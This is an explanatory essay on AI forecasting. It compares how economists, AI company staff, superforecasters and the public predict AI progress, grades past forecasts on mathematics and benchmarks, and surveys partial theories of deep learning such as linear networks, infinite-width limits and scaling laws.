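The best comparison between professions comes from a working paper by Karger and colleagues. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked the same questions of 69 economists, 27 staff of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only 3% of the experts they contacted completed it, even at $100 an hour, so those who did were unusually willing. The team reweighted the economists by experience and continent, which had little effect on the results, but did not reweight the smaller groups.

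The groups gave similar odds to three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. (As in the survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, participants had to judge which description a panel of experts would choose.) Their median forecasts of annual US economic growth were also close, until they had to assume that rapid progress would happen:

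| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even when imagining machines that outdo people at most work by 2030, the economists expected growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s, one percentage point faster and a pace the United States has reached before. They did expect the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Still, their growth forecast implies that AI could surpass most people at most tasks without being transformative in the way the industrial revolution was, at least for a couple of decades.

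Forecasts varied much more within each group than between groups, so a person's profession is a poor guide to what they predict. The middle half of the AI company staff and policy researchers put the chance of slow progress between 16.5% and 60%. The experts also disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

A survey by Anthropic found a much wider gap, between its own staff and the US public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by then. The survey went to 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary.

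Both groups had similar views of what AI could already do. In both, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers conclude that the groups disagree about future capabilities rather than how the economy works. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about AI's effects, but this study compared company staff with the public, so both findings can be true.

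Anthropic's growth figures need more caution. PyTorchKR reports that when the researchers fed people's answers into the company's economic model, it gave median growth in 2030 of 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for staff. Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly what growth they expected, and the answer was 2.4% a year for 2025 to 2029. The slight difference in periods doesn't explain why one figure is more than double the other, so much of the 5.4% probably comes from the model.

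The people who worry most about AI also expect transformative AI soonest. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) reports answers collected that February from 59 people due to attend a meeting on existential risk. Their median year for an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2033, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. They defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. That definition is easier to meet than automating every job, for which ESPAI's date was 2116, but the remaining tenth of jobs can hardly explain the 83-year difference. It is harder to meet than LEAP's definition in one way, because it includes physical jobs, yet LEAP's median expert gave a later date, 2050.

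### Why the groups differ

Inside knowledge could explain some of the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public. Insiders have information that outsiders lack, since most of the strongest evidence in METR's assessment of the company is redacted. Staff also report getting more out of AI. Among people who use it at work, 59% of staff and 26% of US adults say it cuts some tasks to a quarter of the time or less. But if knowledge of unreleased models were the main cause, one might expect the two groups to also disagree about what AI can do today, unless staff were thinking only of public models when they answered.

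Self-selection would produce the same gap without any secret knowledge. People who expect AI to change everything by 2030 have more reason to join an AI company than people who expect little from it. Self-selection is even more likely among the safety leaders because, as the commenter titotal points out, people who think AGI is far away are less likely to make AI safety their career. The survey's organizers acknowledge that their sample leans toward people already convinced of the danger.

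Anthropic could check how much self-selection matters by asking new employees for their views in their first week. If they already answered like their colleagues, the company's secrets could not be the reason for the agreement.

Financial interest is hard to rule out, because people can sincerely believe what suits them. A company seeking investors benefits from the belief that its products will soon do Nobel-level work, and its staff may benefit too. O'Donovan and colleagues advise skepticism toward anyone with a financial or political stake in the technology they are assessing. But money is a poor explanation for early dates in general. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032, a year earlier than the safety leaders' date, and people in national security don't usually own AI companies. The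 comparison is only suggestive, though, because the surveys may define AGI differently.

The remaining explanation is shared culture. One reader complained that the safety survey's organizers had invited people who already agreed, recommended that they read memos by central figures in the group, and then polled them, producing an "echo chamber". An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that their views ranged widely. Their estimates of risk did range widely, from 5% to 95%, but their dates did not, with the middle half falling between 2031 and 2036.

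Shared views matter because they make a sample less informative than it looks. If everyone's errors have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, *n* answers are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 59 people and a correlation of 0.3, chosen here only for illustration, that comes to about three. Adding more people from the same circle could never raise it above 1/0.3, or 3.3. The same applies to ESPAI's thousands of respondents insofar as they attend the same conferences and read the same papers. However, machine-learning researchers disagree with one another far more about dates, so they probably share fewer assumptions. Even experts who know the subject well don't all accept the safety community's view. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that many are skeptical of research on catastrophic risk.

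Self-selection and shared culture probably explain most of the gap between the safety leaders' forecasts and those of other groups. The evidence doesn't support a confident explanation for Anthropic's staff. People with a vested interest or a common background can still be right about early dates, but their agreement shouldn't count as strong confirmation.

### Whether policymakers should defer to AI experts

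In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. Within two weeks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited it when he proposed new global rules. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that he treated one side of a deeply divided field as the view of the whole field. Experts disagree about whether AI will be good or bad, and about whether it will transform society at all.

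AI experts are still worth listening to, because most people understand little about how the technology works. Governments also need the cooperation of the companies that build it, and will find it hard to regulate systems they can't assess. AI Impacts adds that every policy rests on some guess about the future. Guesses by thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whichever official has to decide. They can also correct false beliefs, such as the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried about it.

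Fisher and Severini reply that the disagreement is mostly not technical. They say that people who expect a transformation and people who doubt it differ over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress keeps accelerating. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that every technology levels off, but argues that a steeper successor replaces each one, so overall progress stays exponential. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't help anyone judge whether progress always follows this pattern. Over a century ago, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated in a similar way from coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, has attributed his own worry about extinction partly to being "mildly depressed".

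They also want a wider range of people to count as experts, and they warn that belief in a coming transformation can reinforce itself. A government that thinks AGI is inevitable has a reason to build it first, and its rivals then have a reason to hurry.

Their argument is strongest for predictions decades ahead. It is weaker for the next few years, because people can now measure whether AI is speeding up AI research, and judging those measurements takes technical skill. A wider panel also doesn't guarantee better dates. Historians and philosophers can expose a bad analogy, but they have no record of forecasting AI either. Policymakers would do better to defer to different experts on different questions: builders on what systems can do now and soon, economists on how such systems might spread, and tested forecasters on how much confidence the combined evidence deserves. On all three, they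 should ask for the range of opinion as well as the middle.

Readers can also defer to a group's forecasts without adopting its policy preferences. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 71.8% of economists supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, but only 13.7% supported guaranteeing everyone a job. The public supported both, although its growth forecasts were close to the economists'.

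## How accurate past forecasts have been

Since 2021, researchers, superforecasters and the public have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and programming. Company leaders have more often expected progress sooner than it came. Nearly all of this record concerns desk work, so it is a weaker guide to forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which includes physical work.

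### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened:

*score* = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability a forecaster gave an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem by December 2027. AI solved one in September 2026, so he scored (1 − 0.07)² ≈ 0.86. If AI had failed, he would have scored 0.07² ≈ 0.005.

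A score of 0.86 doesn't prove that 7% was a bad estimate, even though it looks terrible. Events with a 7% chance happen about seven times in a hundred, and even a perfect judge of probabilities would score 0.86 each time one did. But a single event can shift trust between forecasters. If a rival had said 35%, the event was five times as likely on the rival's estimate as on Todd's, which is a reason to take the rival more seriously next time.

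Judging one person properly takes many forecasts. A forecaster's average score improves when their probabilities match how often events happen (calibration) and when they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't (resolution). *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that superforecasters averaged 0.096 on one large set of questions and the general public about 0.121, where lower is better. In a set of 100 questions, giving a 7% chance to an event that then happens raises the average by less than 0.01, so three extra misses of that kind would roughly erase the superforecasters' lead.

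Scores are comparable only when people answered the same questions, because easy questions produce better scores. Errors in AI forecasts also tend to occur together. If progress speeds up in a given year, forecasts about coding, mathematics and revenue may all turn out too low, and ten misses then provide little more evidence about forecasters' accuracy than two or three would.

### The mathematics forecasts

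The largest known error concerns open mathematical problems. In December 2024, respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving one. Their forecasts probably implied only a very small chance of success before September 2026. If the chance is the same every year, a median of 29 years implies about a 4% probability of success within the first 21 months.

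Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered an easier question in 2025, because AI only had to solve a Millennium Prize problem "or substantially assist" in solving one. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. These forecasts score 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16, but one event settled all three, so they count as one miss. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030.

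The solved problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI showed that the equations can sometimes "blow up", meaning that a speed in the fluid becomes infinite. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, and they had a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about 88 hours later. Checking every step by computer, in the proof language Lean, took another 17 hours.

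This closely matches the task in ESPAI, where Grace and colleagues asked when AI could take a list of long-standing unsolved problems and "solve one without more input from humans". Whether OpenAI's agents met the last condition depends on a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using AI heavily. He says OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company. OpenAI says it had heard rumors and that its model did not look up user data. If OpenAI's staff passed on a hint about the method to the agents, the agents had human help.

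In November, Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof satisfies LEAP's wording but not a strict reading of ESPAI's. Even on that strict reading, the 2054 date looks too late. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Probably not all of them needed a decisive human hint.

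Few people predicted this. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of them, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Todd says he missed it partly because he had expected a wide gap between hard problems whose answers somebody already knows and problems that need a new idea. Many researchers probably shared that assumption.

### Benchmarks and contests

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, contains very hard problems whose answers a program can check. At its launch in late 2024, the best model solved 2% of them. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who later contributed problems, describes a feeling that the benchmark would be safe for years and that machines would not score above 5%, but reports scores of 10 to 25% within months. In August 2025 Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, more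 than most panelists expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Forecasts for programming went wrong in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* covers a LEAP survey from late 2025 that included forecasts for the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of coding problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 added two to that total, a smaller advance than the jump in the score suggests.

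In spring 2026, LEAP's panelists also forecast how long METR's time horizon (the length of software task that AI can handle) would be by the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

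The longest-range test comes from the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts also estimated the risk of human extinction. Thirty-eight of its 172 questions have now resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The three benchmarks in the table below cover competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The percentages are the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcome.

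| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% gives a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% gives 0.95. Both scores are bad and look similar, although the experts thought the event nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did. That difference in probability matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to prepare for the event.

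Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, and the fast trend continued. He also read benchmark scores in the wrong way. When a model goes from 2% to 4%, it is tempting to expect another two points next time. But early in a benchmark's life scores tend to multiply, and a score that keeps doubling goes from 4% to 64% in four steps. (It must slow down after that, because it can't pass 100%.)

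### Forecasts that were too fast

The older record is more mixed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on ESPAI's 2016 round, points out that political experts had forecast worse than crude extrapolation, but that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been surprisingly regular. Respondents predicted that many of the survey's milestones would be reached within a decade, so the organizers expected those forecasts to show how reliable the experts were.

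When Grace and colleagues repeated 18 of those task questions in later rounds, researchers gave later dates for 15. These dates are new forecasts, not outcomes, so they don't establish that the 2016 group was too optimistic. Suppose a researcher in 2016 thought a task had the same chance of being achieved each year until it was done, and an even chance of being done within eight years. Her median date would be 2024. If the task still hadn't been done by 2022, the same assumptions would give a median of 2030. Some shift to later dates is therefore normal for any task that hasn't been done yet.

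Part of the slippage may also come from respondents who didn't know what AI could already do. The organizers kept every old task on the list, including any they thought AI had achieved. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* credits the 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 with foresight that few journalists or history teachers would have shown, but says it would be in awe of them "if not for the second survey".

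Company leaders have also erred in the same direction more recently. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the first part had not come true even within Anthropic, the most charitable reading of the claim. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of public predictions, marks the prediction "False in the relevant sense" because a count of lines is not a meaningful measure.

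AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had reached verdicts on five prominent predictions by September 2026 and found only one correct, that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often public forecasts succeed. Some verdicts also depend on the grader. The ledger counts OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. The *AI 2027* scenario made a similar claim, that AIs in 2025 would work more like employees, and its writers judged it fairly accurate.

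Lifland and Kokotajlo have checked their AI 2027 scenario more carefully than most forecasters check theirs. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems. They had expected the top score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. In July they revised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%. After METR published its findings on Anthropic in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress on the scenario's most important measure, how much AI speeds up research, was five months ahead of the forecast.

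Todd's rule of thumb is that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, it should be expected in six to eighteen. The rule can be applied to a forecast that is still open. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. That was roughly 22 months ahead, and tripling the wait, the upper end of Todd's range, gives late 2030. This is a guess, because Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts.

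### The tasks due by 2028

In October 2023, ESPAI respondents gave a number of tasks at least an even chance by 2028. Several can now be checked:

- **Fine-tuning a language model from a one-sentence instruction.** AI can do this. RE-Bench, a METR benchmark, includes a task of this kind, and on five of its seven problems the best model tested by the end of 2025 averaged 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts.
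- **Building a payment website from a specification.** Coding agents can build one. It is less certain that the result is secure every time, but the question was only whether a leading laboratory could manage it within a year if it tried.
- **Writing a good high-school history essay, or simple Python code for sorting a list.** Chatbots did both before the survey went out, so these were forecasts of the past.
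- **Beating the best StarCraft 2 players using only video of the screen.** DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019, but the game passed it information in a more convenient form than video. A laboratory today has little reason to finish the job.

The StarCraft case shows why ESPAI forecasts are hard to score. The survey's organizers define a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year, whether or not any of them wants to, so a task remaining undone does not prove a forecast wrong.

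Researchers expected AI to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard contest for university students, by 2033 at the latest. Three AI systems solved all 12 problems on the 2025 exam with computer-checked proofs. The fastest, described in *LEAP* (2026; unrelated to the forecasting panel of the same name), took 13.7 hours in total, while students get six. Ordinary language models that had to write each proof in one go, without feedback from the proof checker, solved none of the 12, even with 128 attempts at each.

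The near-term forecasts were about right or somewhat cautious, but AI has achieved the harder tasks in an order that researchers did not expect. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, they expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem last, later than wiring a house. AI has now solved such a problem, but it does not yet wire houses.

### Which groups have forecast best

Todd's October 2026 review concludes that, over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The review is informal and relies heavily on benchmarks where scores rose quickly. Other evidence supports much of this ranking. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran forecasting contests from 2021 to 2023 in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such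 as MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' had not.

But researchers' better record on AI may be partly due to optimism about technology in general. In the 2022 tournament, climate experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters, which made their forecasts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. Individually,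 neither experts nor superforecasters beat a simple rule that extends the current trend.

Superforecasters also seem to have adjusted their forecasts since 2022. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, they expected slightly longer METR time horizons than the experts did, and slightly earlier dates for eight-hour tasks and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Readers who discount superforecasters' current forecasts because of their 2022 record may be correcting for an error the superforecasters have already fixed.

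The people with the best results on benchmarks were neither famous researchers nor superforecasters as a group. Epoch AI scored an open survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the end of the year:

| Measure | When asked | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
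| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters came within a percentage point of the actual FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. Todd, who forecast months later and more boldly than most LEAP panelists, expected a lower score for a date a year after that. The earlier forecasters had one advantage, because OpenAI announced much higher scores for its o3 model, including 24% on FrontierMath, around the time they answered.

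The forecasters did less well outside benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected the public to be much more worried than it was. Their median forecasts gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerous its models were in cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is no better than answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but they are a reason not to assume that people who predict test scores well can also predict what AI will do in the world.

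Cautious forecasts about the economy have been accurate so far. Todd and most others expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and it has had none. But superforecasters underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

### How far the errors carry over to human-level AI

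Correcting the HLMI date by the size of past errors assumes that AI will beat forecasts in work such as plumbing by as much as it has in mathematics. Todd expected AI to take more than four years to reach 97% on FrontierMath, and it reached 94% in about one. If HLMI also took a quarter of the expected time, the 24-year wait that researchers predicted in 2023 would shrink to six years, and machines would do everything better than people by 2029.

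HLMI requires machines to be able to do every task, so faster progress on one task brings it closer only if that task would otherwise have delayed it. Mathematics might have, because in 2023 researchers expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem slightly later than they expected HLMI. They said the same of doing the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher. AI has since solved such a problem, and the AI Futures Project now expects AI to take over AI research in 2027. That leaves surgery and other physical work as the main reason to expect a long wait for HLMI.

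None of the scored forecasts in this section are about robots. The closest are the two climate questions about physical technology, where forecasters overestimated progress. Hydrogen plants need land, money and years of construction, and a robot electrician would likewise need factories and safety trials. Two climate questions are weak evidence about robots, but they show that forecasters don't underestimate every technology.

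Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, because a proof checker can quickly reject a wrong answer and a system can try again thousands of times. The Putnam results show how much this feedback helps. No program can check as quickly whether a nurse has calmed a frightened patient. Even RE-Bench, which tests AI systems on AI research, uses well-defined problems with quick feedback, and Epoch AI warns that a high score does not mean that AI research can be automated.

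The best reply is that unexpected progress in desk work could later lead to unexpected progress in physical work such as construction, because AI that is good at research could design better robots and better ways to train them. How quickly this would happen depends on whether robots are held back by a lack of new ideas or by hardware and practice, and past forecasts can't settle that.

Forecasters have repeatedly predicted that AI would take longer to do desk work than it did. This record is more relevant to AGI as LEAP defines it than to HLMI, because LEAP's definition leaves out physical work. LEAP's median expert also chose 2050 before the surprises of autumn 2026. Together, these are a fairly good reason to think 2050 is too late, and a weaker reason to move the HLMI date earlier. However, LEAP's definition covers every desk occupation, and most have no equivalent of a proof checker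 to verify work automatically.

So far, short-term accuracy has been little help in judging who is right about the long term. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate. Some of those who expected it later probably agree with the first group about benchmark scores but think the scores matter less. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was likewise almost unrelated to views on the risk of extinction. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and one asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

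## What a theory of deep learning would explain, and whether researchers expect one

Several partial theories of deep learning explain how some simplified networks learn, and they predict a few facts about large ones, but no theory yet predicts which abilities the next model will have. Some theorists are confident that a much fuller theory is coming. Skeptics mostly doubt that it will explain the things people most want to know.

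### Four meanings of "theory"

People who say that deep learning lacks a theory can mean quite different things. Suppose a company trains a language model and finds that it is good at chemistry. The company might want a theory to explain any of the following:

- why training produced a model that can answer new chemistry questions, and not one that has only memorized old ones
- what a model with ten times as many parameters will be able to do
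- what happens inside the model when it answers a particular question
- what intelligence is, and whether the model has any

Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. The company might be able to predict the larger model's chemistry score with a formula without knowing how either model works out a reaction. Or its researchers might trace every step behind one of a model's answers and still not know why training produced a model that takes those steps.

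Theorists have worked for decades on why trained models do well on new data. Classical statistics suggests that a model with far more parameters (adjustable numbers) than it needs will fit the accidents of its training data and then do badly on anything new. Large neural networks have enough parameters for this to happen, yet they usually do well. *Quick Paper Review*, a skeptical essay from 2026, cites a classic 2016 result that deepened the puzzle by showing that networks easily learn random labels. If somebody labels photographs "cat" or "dog" by tossing a coin, there is no rule to discover, but a large network can still learn the label of every training photograph, though it can only guess on new ones. Since the same network can either memorize or find a general rule, depending on the data, a theory that considers only the network's size can't explain which it will do.

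The nature of intelligence is a different kind of problem, because people disagree about what the word means. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, cites a collection of about 70 definitions in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. Geoffrey Hinton believes that today's language models understand language as people do, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, said in 2024 that AI systems were not even as smart as a house cat. Nguyen thinks they are talking about different aspects of intelligence, Hinton about behavior and LeCun about planning and reasoning. Even a perfect theory of training might not settle such a dispute.

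Some theorists hope for principles that apply to every intelligent system. Poggio (2026), in *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, a draft written with help from Gemini and ChatGPT, proposes two. One is "sparse compositionality", the idea that anything a computer can work out efficiently can be built from small steps that each take few inputs, as a person can add a thousand numbers two at a time. The other is "genericity", roughly the idea that a learnable task shouldn't depend on a special choice of coordinates. Poggio calls the principles logically inevitable but only a first step toward a unified theory. If they are right, they would help explain why networks can learn so many tasks, but a company couldn't use them to predict what its next model will learn.

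### Simplified networks

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious recent case for a theory. The fourteen researchers, mostly at American universities, argue that a theory is already emerging and propose to call it "learning mechanics". The theory would predict averages and other broad features of training, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. They argue that nothing about the training process is hidden, and that prediction is hard mainly because there are so many parameters and they affect one another.

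Simon and colleagues offer five lines of work as evidence. One of them studies networks simple enough to solve with pencil and paper. A deep linear network leaves out the fixed function that normally follows each layer, so its output is just the input multiplied by one layer's parameters after another:

*f*(*x*) = *W*ₗ … *W*₂*W*₁*x*

Such a network can represent only straight-line relationships. But it still learns in a complicated way, because the parameters multiply one another.

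The smallest example has two parameters, *u* and *v*, and multiplies its input by *a* = *uv*. Suppose that the correct multiplier is *s*, that the loss is ½(*s* − *a*)², and that both parameters start out small and equal. If training takes very small steps, *a* changes at the rate

d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

While *a* is close to zero, so is this rate, and almost nothing happens for a while. Then *a* grows faster and faster until it gets close to *s*, where it levels off. If it starts at *a*₀, it gets halfway to *s* after a time of

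*t* = ln((*s* − *a*₀)/*a*₀) / (2*s*)

A larger linear network can learn many patterns at once, and under suitable conditions each follows its own curve of this shape, with *s* measuring how strong the pattern is in the data. If two patterns both start at 0.001, the network is halfway to learning one with *s* = 4 after about 1.0 units of time and one with *s* = 1 after about 3.5. In a set of facts about living things, for example, the difference between plants and animals affects many more facts than the difference between a robin and a canary, so the network would learn to tell plants from animals first.

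Andrew Saxe and colleagues worked this out in 2014, using specially chosen starting values and simplified data. Ordinary networks also often learn simple patterns before complicated ones, so the result seems to reflect something real about them. But nobody has solved the equations for anything like a language model. Simon and colleagues say there is not yet a general framework even for toy networks that include the fixed functions.

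### Infinitely wide networks

Another line of work makes networks easier to analyze by imagining them as infinitely large. Physicists do the same with the ideal gas law, which they derive for infinitely many particles and then apply to the air in a tire. For a neural network, the usual choice is to make each layer infinitely wide, meaning that it has infinitely many neurons. (A neuron is one unit in a layer, which adds up its inputs and passes on a single number.)

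The main discovery is that there is more than one way to do this, and the choice decides whether the network learns anything interesting inside. Suppose that the last layer adds up the outputs of *N* neurons. The sum has to be scaled down to stop it from growing without limit, and a theorist can divide it by √*N* or by *N*. Now suppose that training has to change the output by 1, and that every neuron moves by the same amount *δ* in a helpful direction:

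- Dividing by √*N* gives a change of *N* × *δ*/√*N* = √*N* × *δ*, so each neuron needs to move by only 1/√*N*. With 10,000 neurons, that is 0.01.
- Dividing by *N* gives a change of *N* × *δ*/*N* = *δ*, so each neuron has to move by 1, however many there are.

When theorists divide by √*N*, the neurons of a very wide network hardly change during training. The network learns by making tiny adjustments to the random features it started with, which researchers call "lazy" training. When theorists divide by *N*, the neurons change a lot and come to respond to patterns in the data, which researchers call "rich" training. Theorists spent several years on lazy networks because they are much easier to analyze, but real networks learn new features, which the lazy theory doesn't describe.

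The difference also appears in small networks. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a "student" network with 200 neurons learns to copy a "teacher" with three. Multiplying the student's output by 0.1 makes its neurons grow and line up with the teacher's three. With a multiplier of 30, the neurons barely move. The loss falls in both cases, so someone who looked only at the loss could easily miss that the two students learned differently.

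Theorists who use this method assume that a real network approximates an infinite one, as a digital photograph approximates a continuous scene. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and admit that nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely. They say it would be refuted if being finite gave networks a general benefit that no other method could provide.

### Scaling laws

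Simple laws that describe large networks, whether or not anyone can explain them, are the evidence that matters most for forecasting. The best known are scaling laws. If a network has enough data and computing power, its loss depends on its number of parameters *N* roughly as

*L*(*N*) = *c* + *aN*^(−*α*)

The constant *c* is the part of the loss that no network can remove, because nobody can always guess the next word of a text. The rest is the reducible loss, and the exponent *α* determines how fast it falls as the number of parameters grows. With *α* = 0.1, using ten times as many parameters cuts the reducible loss by about 21%, since 10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 21%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.1) = 1,024 times as many parameters.

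The table applies this to an invented model with *c* = 1.5 and a reducible loss of 1 at a billion parameters. The last column converts the loss back into *e*^(−*L*), the probability the model typically gives to the correct next word.

| Parameters | Reducible loss | Total loss | Typical probability of the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 2.50 | 8.2% |
| 10 billion | 0.79 | 2.29 | 10.1% |
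| 100 billion | 0.63 | 2.13 | 11.9% |
| 1 trillion | 0.50 | 2.00 | 13.5% |

Similar laws hold for the amount of data and computing power. Nguyen counts them among the few theories in the field that work far outside the range where researchers first tested them. Developers can therefore use them to plan large training runs, although researchers are still revising their exact form.

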